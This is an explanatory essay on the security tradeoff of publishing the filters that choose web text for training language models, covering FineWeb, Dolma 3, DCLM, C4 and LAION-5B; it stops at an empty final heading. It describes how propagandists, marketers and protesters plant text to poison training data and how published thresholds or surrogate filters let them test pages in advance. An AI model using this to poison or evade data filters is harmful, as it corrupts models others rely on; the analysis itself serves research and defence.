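# Publishing or hiding the filters that select AI training text: the security tradeoff

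## How web text is selected for training, and what can be disclosed about it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. Raw web pages make poor training material because they contain menus, cookie notices and lists of keywords, and the same article may appear on hundreds of sites. Developers therefore use a curation pipeline, a series of steps that extracts the text, identifies its language, filters it and removes duplicates. Some developers publish their full pipeline, while others keep it as a trade secret. This choice affects security because some people post text online to influence the models that will later train on it, and anyone who can run a published filter can test text against it before posting.

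### From crawl to dataset

Most of the pipelines that outsiders can study begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to supply web archives to researchers who could not afford to build their own. It publishes a new crawl about once a month and reports that the October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. It also says, citing a Mozilla Foundation study (2024), that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Others do the filtering. The Mozilla Foundation explains that Common Crawl deliberately curates very little and leaves in hate speech, for example, so that people can use the archive to study it.

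Common Crawl's crawler may never fetch an article about tomato blight on a small gardening site. The organisation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe its archive as a sample of the web, which generally holds a random subset of any one site. Nagel (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, explained that the organisation picks new addresses using ranking signals and a random factor, and caps the number from each site according to the site's harmonic centrality. This measure adds up, over every other site, one divided by the number of links on the shortest path between the two, so sites near the core of the web score higher than isolated ones.

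If the crawler fetches the page, Common Crawl stores the raw HTML and a plain-text version. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, compared the two while building FineWeb, a large public dataset from the AI company Hugging Face. The plain-text version kept too much menu and boilerplate text, and models trained on it did worse than models trained on text extracted from the HTML by a separate program. Extraction ought to drop the gardening page's menu and cookie notice, but whether it keeps the readers' comments depends on the program.

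A small classifier then estimates the probability that the text is in the language the developer wants, and pages scoring below a cutoff are discarded. The developer next applies heuristic rules, which are hand-written tests of a page's form. They count words, measure repetition, look for very common words such as "the", or check how many lines end in punctuation. None of them tests whether a page's claims are true, such as a claim that a given spray works against blight.

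These crude tests remove much of the text. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the heuristic steps removed 76% of the Common Crawl pool and the English filter removed another 2.5%. The survival rate, meaning the share of text left after all or part of a pipeline has run, was therefore a little over a fifth for these steps alone. The filters are ordered partly to save computation. The same pages survive whichever of them runs first, so the slow language filter can run last, when fewer pages remain.

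A quality classifier is a trained model that scores each page, and the developer keeps the pages whose score passes a threshold. It gives high scores to pages that resemble the examples its makers chose. According to Penedo and colleagues, OpenAI trained its classifier for GPT-3 on Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The FineWeb team also built FineWeb-Edu, a smaller collection of pages that a classifier rated as highly educational.

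Deduplication removes near-copies, and its place in the sequence varies between pipelines. For FineWeb, the team broke each page into overlapping runs of five words, turned these into short numerical fingerprints, grouped pages that were at least roughly 75% alike, and kept one page from each group at random. Whether a page is kept therefore depends on every other page in the collection, whereas the other filters score each page by itself. If forty sites have copied the blight article, deduplication may remove the original and keep a copy.

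These filters are meant to remove poor text. Penedo and colleagues chose theirs by experiment, training more than 70 small models on differently prepared data and preferring the steps whose models scored best on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. That procedure doesn't measure how well a rule works against a writer who is trying to get past it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, make a similar point about current pipelines in general, whose filters target low-quality or unnatural language and were not designed specifically to detect hostile insertions. Such filters assume that a document's surface quality reflects its content, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call a strong assumption in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Judged by its surface, a fluent, well-punctuated article that recommends a useless blight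 treatment looks like a good one.

### Who plants text, and why

A seeder is anyone who puts text on the web to influence models later trained on it, so the term covers people with very little in common.

Propagandists have received the most press coverage. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network as a group of 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and friendly influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, and called the practice "LLM grooming". DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) treats that purpose as almost certain and reports an audit that found Pravda content in Common Crawl. However, all the filters described above are applied after Common Crawl collects pages, so a page's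 presence there doesn't show that it was used for training.

Marketers have the more ordinary aim of getting chatbots to recommend their clients, and Common Crawl encourages them. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026), by Common Crawl employee Burns, presents a free guide for search-engine specialists with the slogan "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." Burns's earlier post, *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (2026), describes a consultant's free tool that looks up the harmonic centrality of some 18 million domains, so that a company can see how it ranks for crawling against its competitors. Common Crawl had published these figures for years before marketers started using them. According to its *cc-webgraph-statistics*, artificial link patterns inflate harmonic centrality less easily than PageRank, the older way of ranking sites by their incoming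 links, which gives Common Crawl a reason to prefer it. Because anyone can look up the figures, any protection the measure offers comes from being hard to fake.

Protesters want to harm AI companies, or at least cost them money. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "crawler tarpits", programs that trap an AI company's crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time and bandwidth. Poison Fountain serves text and code that read normally but are wrong. This kind of sabotage seems to be uncommon. In the Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over AI, Zhang and colleagues found that 55.8% of anti-AI actions targeted crawling or training data, mainly by altering images so that models learn badly from them, and only 4.6% of all actions involved data poisoning.

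Some seeders mean well and worry that models learn to behave badly from the many stories in which AI behaves badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of such text. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores, a measure of how often they favour harmful or unwanted conduct, from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not erase it. Aaron Silverbook had already sought money on Manifund for a similar project, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, and in *Silicon Morality Plays* he announced five thousand AI-generated novels. In his second progress report, *Special Persona Training*, he acknowledges that this exact approach may have limited use. *Make the future non-human beings deserve* describes a similar collection about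 AI that protects animals and other non-humans, which its organisers plan to offer directly to laboratories. This is closer to the method of Tice and colleagues, who put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a seeder who relies on the open web must first get documents through a filtering pipeline.

Knowing the filter probably helps some of these people more than others. A firm promoting a single product page has no other page to rely on if that one fails, so it has more to gain from testing the page against the filter than a network of 150 sites, which can publish in bulk and accept heavy losses at every step.

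### Six levels of disclosure

Between a secret pipeline and a fully published one there are several places to stop. Each gives researchers and seeders different things.

| What the developer discloses | What a researcher can do with it | What a seeder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Study the finished model from outside | Guess, perhaps with other developers' public filters as a guide |
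| A description in prose | Compare general approaches | Learn which sources and kinds of page the developer favours |
| The code | Rerun the steps with other settings, and look for bugs | Learn which features of a page count |
| Thresholds and classifier weights | Reproduce the score of any page, and test the scoring for bias | Compute the same score in private before posting |
| The resulting dataset | Search it, count what it holds, train on it | Check whether earlier plantings survived |
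| The rejected pages | Find good text that the filters threw away | See which plantings failed |

A closed pipeline is one that outsiders know only from a general description, or not at all. Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat their curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3 and Mixtral, but their developers did not release the training data and disclosed very little about how they prepared it.

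A prose description of a filter may help people trying to plant text in training data more than it helps researchers. OpenAI reported that it trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points of "karma", Reddit's tally of votes. This told readers where eligible pages came from, but researchers still could not rebuild the dataset exactly because OpenAI did not specify its deduplication method. OpenAI had already collected the pages, so anyone planting text could use the rule only to target a later dataset built the same way.

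A seeder probably gains the most when a developer publishes thresholds and weights in addition to code. Code alone might show that a pipeline measures repetition, but the thresholds show how much repetition is too much. With the weights, anyone can compute a page's exact score as often as they like without the developer knowing. Graf and colleagues include this ability in their threat model, in which the attacker can run publicly released filtering tools but has no access to the developer's training code or data. Even so, nobody can be certain in advance that a page will end up in the training data, because crawling is partly random and deduplication depends on pages that other people have yet to write.

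A developer who releases the code, thresholds, weights and resulting dataset has an open pipeline. The dataset lets both seeders and investigators check whether pages the seeders planted last year got in. DFRLab could search for Pravda material because Common Crawl is public. Outsiders cannot run that search on a closed dataset.

FineWeb's history suggests that publishing rejected pages, the fullest level of disclosure, can expose filtering mistakes that the finished dataset alone would not show. The team first deduplicated all 96 of its crawls against one another, which removed as much as 90% of the text from the oldest, and was surprised to find that models hardly improved. They then took a crawl from 2013 and trained one model on the roughly 31 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) that had survived and another on 171 billion tokens that had been discarded. The model trained on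 the discarded text was better. When the team read samples, they found that the surviving text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, and they switched to deduplicating each crawl separately. RedPajama v2, another public dataset, comes close to this level of disclosure because its makers released 84 crawls unfiltered, with labels from several well-known filters attached.

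Developers don't have to follow these levels of disclosure in order. They could release a dataset and its rejected pages but withhold the classifier's weights. This would only partly protect the classifier, because someone else could train an imitation using the kept and rejected pages as labelled examples. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes a similar weakness in hidden models generally. An attacker who can observe a model's outputs can train a substitute, and inputs that fool the substitute are likely to fool the original. A substitute trained to imitate a hidden text filter is called a surrogate filter.

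### The case against relying on secrecy

In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. One was that the system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a secret key, which users can replace if it leaks. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated this as an assumption: "The enemy knows the system being used." A designer who accepts it tests the system against a fully informed opponent from the start. The text filters described above have no obvious equivalent of the key, and whether they could be given one is a separate question.

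Security through obscurity is the opposite practice, relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a defence works. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) review what the security field has learned about it and what follows for openness in AI. They concede that hiding a design can help. If a designer builds in every good protection available and also keeps the design secret, an attacker has to work out the design before looking for weaknesses, which may well make the attack harder. But they oppose relying on secrecy, for two reasons.

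Hall and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on secrecy for security. The first is that doing so is risky at best and at worst creates a false sense of security. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it in public, and a malicious person may find it unaided. Papernot adds that an insider can leak a hidden model. The second reason, which Hall and colleagues base on decades of experience, is that secrecy also weakens systems indirectly and more slowly, because outsiders cannot report faults and designers elsewhere cannot learn from them. However, they cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people actually study it and developers fix the problems found.

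This does not commit them to publishing every detail. They report wide support for graded disclosure of newly found flaws, in which the finder tells the developer first and the public later, after allowing time for a fix. That practice doesn't suit training filters well. A developer can fix the filter before building the next dataset, but Graf and colleagues note that a model that has already learned from planted text may need retraining from scratch.

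A more serious difficulty in applying the argument to text filters comes from Hall and colleagues themselves. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Many AI systems depend on measures that stand in for what their designers want, and disclosure makes those measures easier to game. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue in security research, where publishing a sound cipher does not make it worse at encrypting. They still see important benefits in disclosing such measures, because an analysis that leaves them out will probably be badly incomplete. But a quality score is also a stand-in. It rates resemblance to Wikipedia or educational writing because nobody has a direct test for text worth learning from, so publishing it may have a drawback that publishing a cipher does not.

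Timing affects how much publishing a filter helps an attacker. Papernot observes that an attacker generally has less work to do when the defender must commit first. A developer who publishes a filter and runs it unchanged on next month's crawl has committed first. Writing a new filter for pages already in the archive avoids this, because attackers can no longer change the stored copies.

Graf and colleagues write that how far attackers can exploit what open pipelines reveal "remains to be analyzed". Neither the principle nor Goodhart's law can settle this, because neither quantifies what a seeder gains from knowing the filter or what everyone else loses if developers hide it.

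## FineWeb and Dolma: what an open pipeline publishes

FineWeb's makers published its filtering rules and most of the cutoffs, so anyone can check a web page against part of the curation pipeline with simple arithmetic. Dolma 3, the dataset that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its Olmo 3 models, has similar documentation but handles quality differently. Both teams also released their classifiers, processing code and finished data.

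### FineWeb's rules and where the numbers came from

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb from Common Crawl's raw HTML, using a program called trafilatura to extract the text. They then applied a blocklist of adult sites and kept a page only if a language classifier gave English a score of at least 0.65. Next, they applied the quality and repetition rules of MassiveText, the dataset behind DeepMind's Gopher model, with the original thresholds. About 36 trillion tokens remained, and deduplicating each crawl separately reduced that to 20 trillion.

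The deduplication has no sharp similarity cutoff. The program computes 112 fingerprints for each page, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. For two pages with similarity s, any one fingerprint agrees with probability s, and all eight in a group agree with probability s⁸. The chance that the pages are treated as duplicates is therefore 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% for pages that are 70% alike, 77% at 75% and 98.8% at 85%.

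The team then tested the filtering rules from C4, an older public dataset. These rules delete lines that mention JavaScript or a cookie policy, or that don't end in punctuation. They also discard pages that are very short or contain a curly bracket or the filler text "lorem ipsum". The punctuation rule gave the largest improvement of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, but it removed about 30% of all tokens, so the team left it out. The other rules together removed about 7% and did better than the punctuation rule alone.

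To find a gentler substitute, the team compared two versions of the 2013 crawl. The version from its failed attempt to deduplicate all the crawls against one another served as the sample of poor text, and the version deduplicated separately served as the good one. The team computed more than 50 statistics on both and looked for values that were more common in the poor sample. For example, pages with fewer than 12% of their lines ending in punctuation were much more common there. This comparison produced 16 candidate rules.

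To choose between candidate filters, the FineWeb team applied each one to a 2019 crawl, trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens of the result, and compared their average scores on eight benchmarks. They adopted three rules, which remove a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. After all the processing steps, 96 crawls yielded 15 trillion tokens.

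The exact cutoffs rest on small differences in score. All 16 candidates scored between 42.03% and 42.93%, and moving the short-line cutoff from 0.67 to 0.69 lowered the score only from 42.65% to 42.58%. The experiments support a rule of roughly this kind much more strongly than they support the exact number, and the team could probably have picked a nearby value without harming the dataset.

### One page, three tests

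Suppose the blight article from the small gardening site has 20 lines when it reaches these three tests. Twelve are headings and list items of 20 characters each. Six are paragraphs of 180 characters each, all ending in a full stop. The other two are the same 90-character invitation to join a mailing list, repeated at the top and bottom of the page, with no full stop. Not counting line breaks, the page has 12 × 20 + 6 × 180 + 2 × 90 = 1,500 characters.

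| Test | The page's value | FineWeb removes a page at | Distance from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines ending in punctuation | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 | 0.12 or less | Four lines (it would fail with two) |
| Characters in duplicated lines | 90 ÷ 1,500 = 0.06 | 0.10 or more | 60 characters (it would fail with 150) |
| Lines under 30 characters | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | 0.67 or more | Two lines (it would fail with 14) |

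The page passes all three. C4's discarded punctuation rule would have deleted 14 of its 20 lines and kept only the paragraphs.

The duplicate-line figure depends on whether the first copy of a repeated line counts. DataTrove, the processing library that Hugging Face released with FineWeb, counts only the later copies, as shown by a function that CarisMu copied into a documentation page on Hugging Face. If both copies of the invitation counted, the figure would be 180 ÷ 1,500 = 0.12 and the page would fail. The phrase "characters in duplicated lines" could describe either method.

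### The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu

The article is now in FineWeb, but FineWeb-Edu has a stricter filter. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt told the model to add points one at a time, the first for some basic information on an educational topic and the fifth for outstanding teaching material for schoolchildren. The team asked for grade-school and middle-school material so that the model wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

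Running a model of that size over 15 trillion tokens would have cost far too much, so the team trained a small one to imitate it. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression fitted to 410,000 of Llama's ratings predicts the rating from those numbers. The pipeline rounds the prediction to a whole number and keeps pages that score at least 3, so a raw prediction just above 2.5 is enough.

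On the other 50,000 rated pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted pages that Llama had rated at least 3, with recall, the share of pages rated at least 3 that the classifier accepted. The score therefore measures agreement with Llama, not with teachers. The team also used the same 50,000 pages to choose the best version of the classifier, which tends to inflate the score. Still, models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better than those trained on FineWeb, as the team intended. They scored 37% against 33% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 57% against 46% on the science questions of ARC.

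The three handwritten tests let through about 78% of the text that reaches them. An ordinary well-formed article will usually pass even if its author has never heard of the thresholds, so publishing them probably helps a seeder little. Being able to compute a score in advance should matter much more with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which keeps less than 9% of FineWeb (1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens). The classifier favours education and history and reduces the share of business, entertainment and travel, which puts seeders writing on those last three subjects at a disadvantage.

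### Dolma 3 and the DCLM classifier

Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls, none later than December 2024. According to *Olmo 3*, Dolma 3's heuristic rules closely follow those of DCLM, a research project that compares ways of filtering a shared pool of web text. The rules remove blocklisted sites, very short or very long pages, pages heavy with symbols or repetition, and common spam phrases. Together with the English filter and sentence-level rules, they cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Deduplication then reduced these to 9.7 billion. Dolma 3 keeps the most recently crawled document in each group of near-copies, whereas FineWeb keeps one at random.

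Dolma 3's quality classifier also descends from DCLM's. Both use fastText, a simple, fast program that classifies a page by the words in it. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the DCLM paper, explains that the researchers left most of fastText's settings alone, though they tried adding pairs of neighbouring words, and focused on choosing examples of good text. They worried that some content in those examples could lead the classifier to rely on "spurious" features instead of a page's main contents. DCLM's good examples came from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. For Dolma 3, Ai2 added two sets of chatbot conversations. A page therefore scores high if its vocabulary resembles that of a helpful answer, whereas FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours pages closer to a school lesson.

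DCLM applies one cutoff to every page. To make a dataset of 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, it would take the best-scoring quarter. Ai2 instead sorts pages into 24 topics, ranks them by score within each topic, and divides each ranking into 20 tiers. A curve for each topic then sets how many copies of a page go into the training data. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the bottom 40% of pages get no copies and the top 5% get the maximum of seven.

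The area under a topic's curve sets how much text the topic supplies, so an area of 2 means twice as many tokens as the pool holds on that topic. To set the topic shares, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to choose a mixture predicted to do well. That mixture greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. The rank a page needs can therefore differ between topics, and no single score guarantees entry. The blight article competes with other pages on its own topic, and a higher score still helps above the cutoff because a page near the top may appear several times in the training data.

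Dolma 3 also contains academic PDFs, which go through separate rules. One rule removes any document in which spam or search-optimisation keywords make up more than 0.4% of the words. This is one of the few published thresholds in either pipeline that targets text written to influence a machine.

### What the two projects release, and their reasons

| Level of disclosure | FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | Dolma 3 |
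|---|---|---|
| Description in prose | Paper with the experiments behind each choice | Technical report |
| Code | DataTrove and the script that builds FineWeb | Public repository and deduplication tool |
| Thresholds and classifier weights | Cutoffs, the educational classifier and Llama's ratings | Topic and quality classifiers, and the method for setting the curves |
| Resulting dataset | Both datasets | The training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens |
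| Rejected pages | Only those that FineWeb-Edu's classifier turned down, which remain in FineWeb | Those that the quality step dropped, which remain in the larger pool |

Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* holds over 9 trillion tokens from before the quality and mixing steps. Anyone can compare it with the final mix to find some of the pages Ai2 rejected. DCLM goes further by publishing its raw extracted text as well as its filtered dataset and classifier. To recover pages removed by the earlier rules of FineWeb or Dolma 3, a researcher would have to run the filtering code on the original Common Crawl data.

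Penedo and colleagues say they wanted to narrow the gap between proprietary and public knowledge, and to spare other developers the work of curation. That work included about 80,000 hours on H100 chips for their comparison models and another 6,000 to score FineWeb with the educational classifier.

Ai2 puts more weight on research into the models themselves. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, lists uses of fully open models, including tracing behaviour to training data and studying how models acquire and forget knowledge. Ai2's launch post for *Olmo 3* also advertises "full traceability back to training data". *Organize the Web* (2025), which introduced the topic labels that Dolma 3 uses, adds that better documentation could help policymakers and end users understand a model.

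Outsiders have also helped with faults, as Hall and colleagues would hope. In the acknowledgements of *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the dataset's first version, the team thanks Vitaliy Chiley for suggesting a fix to a random-number bug that had affected how the data was shuffled. This is a small example, and he may not have needed the published code to help.

### What a reader of the filters still can't predict

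All this documentation describes what happened to pages that Common Crawl had already collected. The gardener can't learn from it whether the crawler will fetch her next article, or which filters the article will go through.

On the second point, FineWeb is the more predictable of the two. Hugging Face has kept adding new crawls to the same dataset, and its *FineWeb* card lists several from 2025. A copy of the changelog runs to version 1.4.0, from July of that year. Someone who read the paper in 2024 and posted a page the following winter could reasonably expect the published rules to apply. But the dataset has also changed in ways no reader of the paper could have foreseen. In the changelog, Hugging Face (2024) reports reprocessing 11 crawls after finding a deduplication bug, and later removing certain domains in response to a cease-and-desist notice.

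Ai2 has changed its filters far more between versions. For the original Dolma, it judged quality with handwritten rules from MassiveText and C4. For Dolma 3, it took the rules from DCLM and added the quality classifier and the topic curves. Anyone who had tailored a page to the original filters would have prepared for the wrong ones. Dolma 3's crawls end in 2024, so a page posted today can only go through a later version's filters.

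Other developers filter the published datasets again. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Ai2 model, applied DCLM's classifier with its own cutoff and kept about 65.6% of the first stage's web text for a later stage of training. *FineWeb HQ Classifiers* describes a dataset that keeps only the top 10% of FineWeb, as scored by a different classifier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopted Dolma 3's 20 quality tiers and its method of repeating the best pages, but trained a new classifier on several hundred thousand labelled documents.

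These examples show that a seeder can learn only a limited amount from any one published filter, but that filter is still useful because developers borrow heavily from one another. Ai2 used DCLM's classifier to select text for one model and modeled its next classifier on it, and the Beam developers used it as the baseline for their own. A page that scores well on DCLM's classifier is more likely than average to score well on its successors, if they reward similar writing. None of these reports measures how closely the old and new scores agree on the same pages.

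### Would a description be enough?

Developers would have less reason to publish their filters' code and weights if describing the filters in prose provided the scientific benefits of openness. Whether a description is enough depends on what a researcher wants to reproduce.

Rebuilding the same dataset page by page requires the list of crawls, the exact programs and blocklists, every threshold, the order of the steps, the classifier weights and the outcome of every random choice in deduplication. Even developers who want to meet this standard find it hard. Ai2 (2025) says it released Dolma 3 in full, but *Olmo 3* describes the published mixes in a footnote as "reconstructions" of the data sampled during training.

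FineWeb's paper is unusually detailed but still falls short as a set of instructions. The main text puts the duplicate-line cutoff at 0.1, while a table in the appendix puts it at 0.01. Both report that 12.47% of tokens were removed, so they presumably describe the same experiment and one cutoff is a misprint. The invented blight page, at 0.06, would pass the 0.1 cutoff but fail the 0.01 cutoff.

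The paper also gives the steps in two different orders. The main text puts deduplication before the C4 rules and the three new tests, while the accompanying data card puts it after them. The order affects which pages survive. Suppose two sites carry nearly the same article, and one copy has enough extra short lines to fail a filter. If deduplication runs first, it may keep only the failing copy, and the filter then removes the article entirely. If the filters run first, the good copy remains. A researcher can settle both questions by reading the code. *Common Crawl Snapshot Processing*, which covers another public dataset, TxT360, prints that dataset's filtering code and compares it with the versions in Dolma, DataTrove or RedPajama v2.

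Building an equally good dataset seems much easier. Penedo and colleagues took the crawl that C4 came from, did their own basic filtering and deduplication, and then applied all of C4's rules. A model trained on the resulting dataset matched one trained on C4 on HellaSwag. This is only one benchmark, and the match doesn't show that the two datasets contain the same pages.

Ai2 made a more direct attempt with SwallowMath and SwallowCode, two datasets that other researchers had made by having a language model rewrite existing text. SwallowMath carried licence restrictions, so Ai2 followed the same recipe with a different model. *Olmo 3* measures each dataset by how much brief training on it raises a model's test scores. The remade mathematics set raised the score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original, though it was also larger. The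 remade code set raised the score on a programming test by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original, and by 13.5 only when Ai2 used two and a half times as much of it. These recipes rewrite text instead of filtering it, and Ai2 had more than a prose description to work from, including the original mathematics prompt. The results suggest that following a good recipe usually produces a useful dataset, but that nobody can predict how its quality will compare with the original's.

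A description may thus be enough for a developer who wants a good training set. Someone who wants to trace a model's behaviour to particular pages, or to check whether a classifier gives lower scores to one group's writing, also needs the dataset and a way to score pages.

Gaps in a description hinder a seeder much less than they hinder a researcher. A researcher who guesses wrong about whether a threshold is 0.1 or 0.01 builds a different dataset, but a page with no repeated lines passes either way. So a developer who describes heuristic rules only in prose gives up exact reproduction and still reveals most of what a page needs to pass.

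Quality classifiers are different because a description of the model isn't enough to calculate a page's score. Withholding the weights would therefore stop both auditors and seeders from scoring pages, though perhaps not for long. *Olmo 3* names the public sources of its classifier's training examples, so a reader could use them to train a surrogate filter without the original weights.

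## C4 and LAION: what outsiders found in open datasets

Outsiders have found serious faults in C4 and LAION-5B, two public datasets older than FineWeb and Dolma 3. One of the filters for C4, the text dataset whose rules the FineWeb team tested, removed a large share of the pages written in some varieties of English. The filters for LAION-5B, a collection of links to captioned images, let through links to images of child sexual abuse. These two cases are the best evidence that publishing a dataset is worthwhile, though in both the repair was slow or incomplete.

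### The word blocklist in C4

Google researchers made C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and published scripts for recreating it, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the dataset and put it online for anyone to download. They also released the unfiltered English pages and a version that skips only the blocklist filter, which discards any page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms. The list's compilers wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

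Comparing C4 with the version that skips the blocklist shows which pages the list removed. They make up 7.6% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). On average they are more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

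They then estimated which variety of English each page was written in, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest.

Dodge and colleagues measured how strongly identity words were associated with removal by comparing how often a word and a removal occur together with how often they would by chance. They give no removal rates for these words. Words for sexual orientation had the strongest association, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of page that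 C4's makers wanted to remove.

The dialect figures are less reliable than they look. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, their name for the dialect, to read 1,054 C4 pages that the same model had assigned to it. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages where the model was least confident, but in only 23.0% of those where it was most confident. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the 42% is probably keyword pages of little value.

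This correction doesn't change the direction of the finding. A separate program that looks for grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "he at home", found each one less often after the blocklist had run. Deas and colleagues also recounted the pages with the original model and found 447,032 before the blocklist and 280,604 after, which implies a removal rate of 37%.

Anyone could read the word list and suspect that it would remove medical pages, but measuring these rates required the rejected pages, which Google had not published. Dodge and colleagues could recover them because the code was public and Common Crawl had kept the original snapshot.

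A vetted auditor with access to Google's own copy could have calculated the same percentages, but only if Google had invited one and the auditor had thought to check dialects. A private audit seems less likely to have led to the correction by Deas and colleagues, who went back to the data four years later without needing anyone's permission. Publishing the list did little harm to security, since a seeder could learn from it only which obscene words to avoid, and few marketers or propagandists would have used those words anyway.

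### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, assembled LAION-5B in the summer of 2022 from links in Common Crawl. The dataset holds about 5.85 billion web addresses of images, with captions and some automatic scores but not the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it has to download them. Stable Diffusion's developers trained that popular image generator on parts of the dataset. In its withdrawal statement, LAION (2023) said it had developed and published its own filters against illegal content before releasing any data.

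In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies the misuse of technology, began checking the dataset. His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so the researchers never had to view the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the study found 3,226 suspected images, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report.

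LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, 255 days later. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes such images, and with a further list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found, which left 5.5 billion. Users must now state their affiliation before downloading.

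LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links probably no longer work, but the bound covers only images that these organisations already knew about. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times what he had found. He could not check the roughly 30% of sampled links that were dead, but developers may have trained models on those images while the links still worked.

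Thiel needed access to the dataset to make this finding. He thought some of LAION's filter keywords were poorly chosen, but nobody could have counted the images from the keywords alone. Human Rights Watch (2024) also examined the open data and identified personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. LAION removed the links that the organisation sent it.

A vetted auditor could have found the known abuse images earlier. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out every known image if it had consulted a child-safety organisation while assembling the dataset. Even with the dataset open, vetted bodies did much of the checking, because the law bars ordinary researchers from searching for such material.

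A private audit before release would also have avoided two problems that openness created. First, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean or recall when no central body hosts the data. Second, a public record of changes would have given readers a list of the illegal addresses. LAION prevented this by removing tens of millions of other links at the same time, so comparing the old and new versions does not single out the illegal ones.

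LAION repaired the dataset using fingerprints of all the images, which it had computed as a security measure in early 2023 after researchers warned that attackers could buy expired domains listed in the dataset and swap the pictures. The fingerprints let LAION find the abuse images without opening any links.

Thiel could start work without being appointed as an auditor or asking LAION because the data was public. He suspects that closed image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. No comparable count exists for them, so the scandal over an open dataset is weak evidence that open datasets are worse.

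### State-scripted text in open and closed training data

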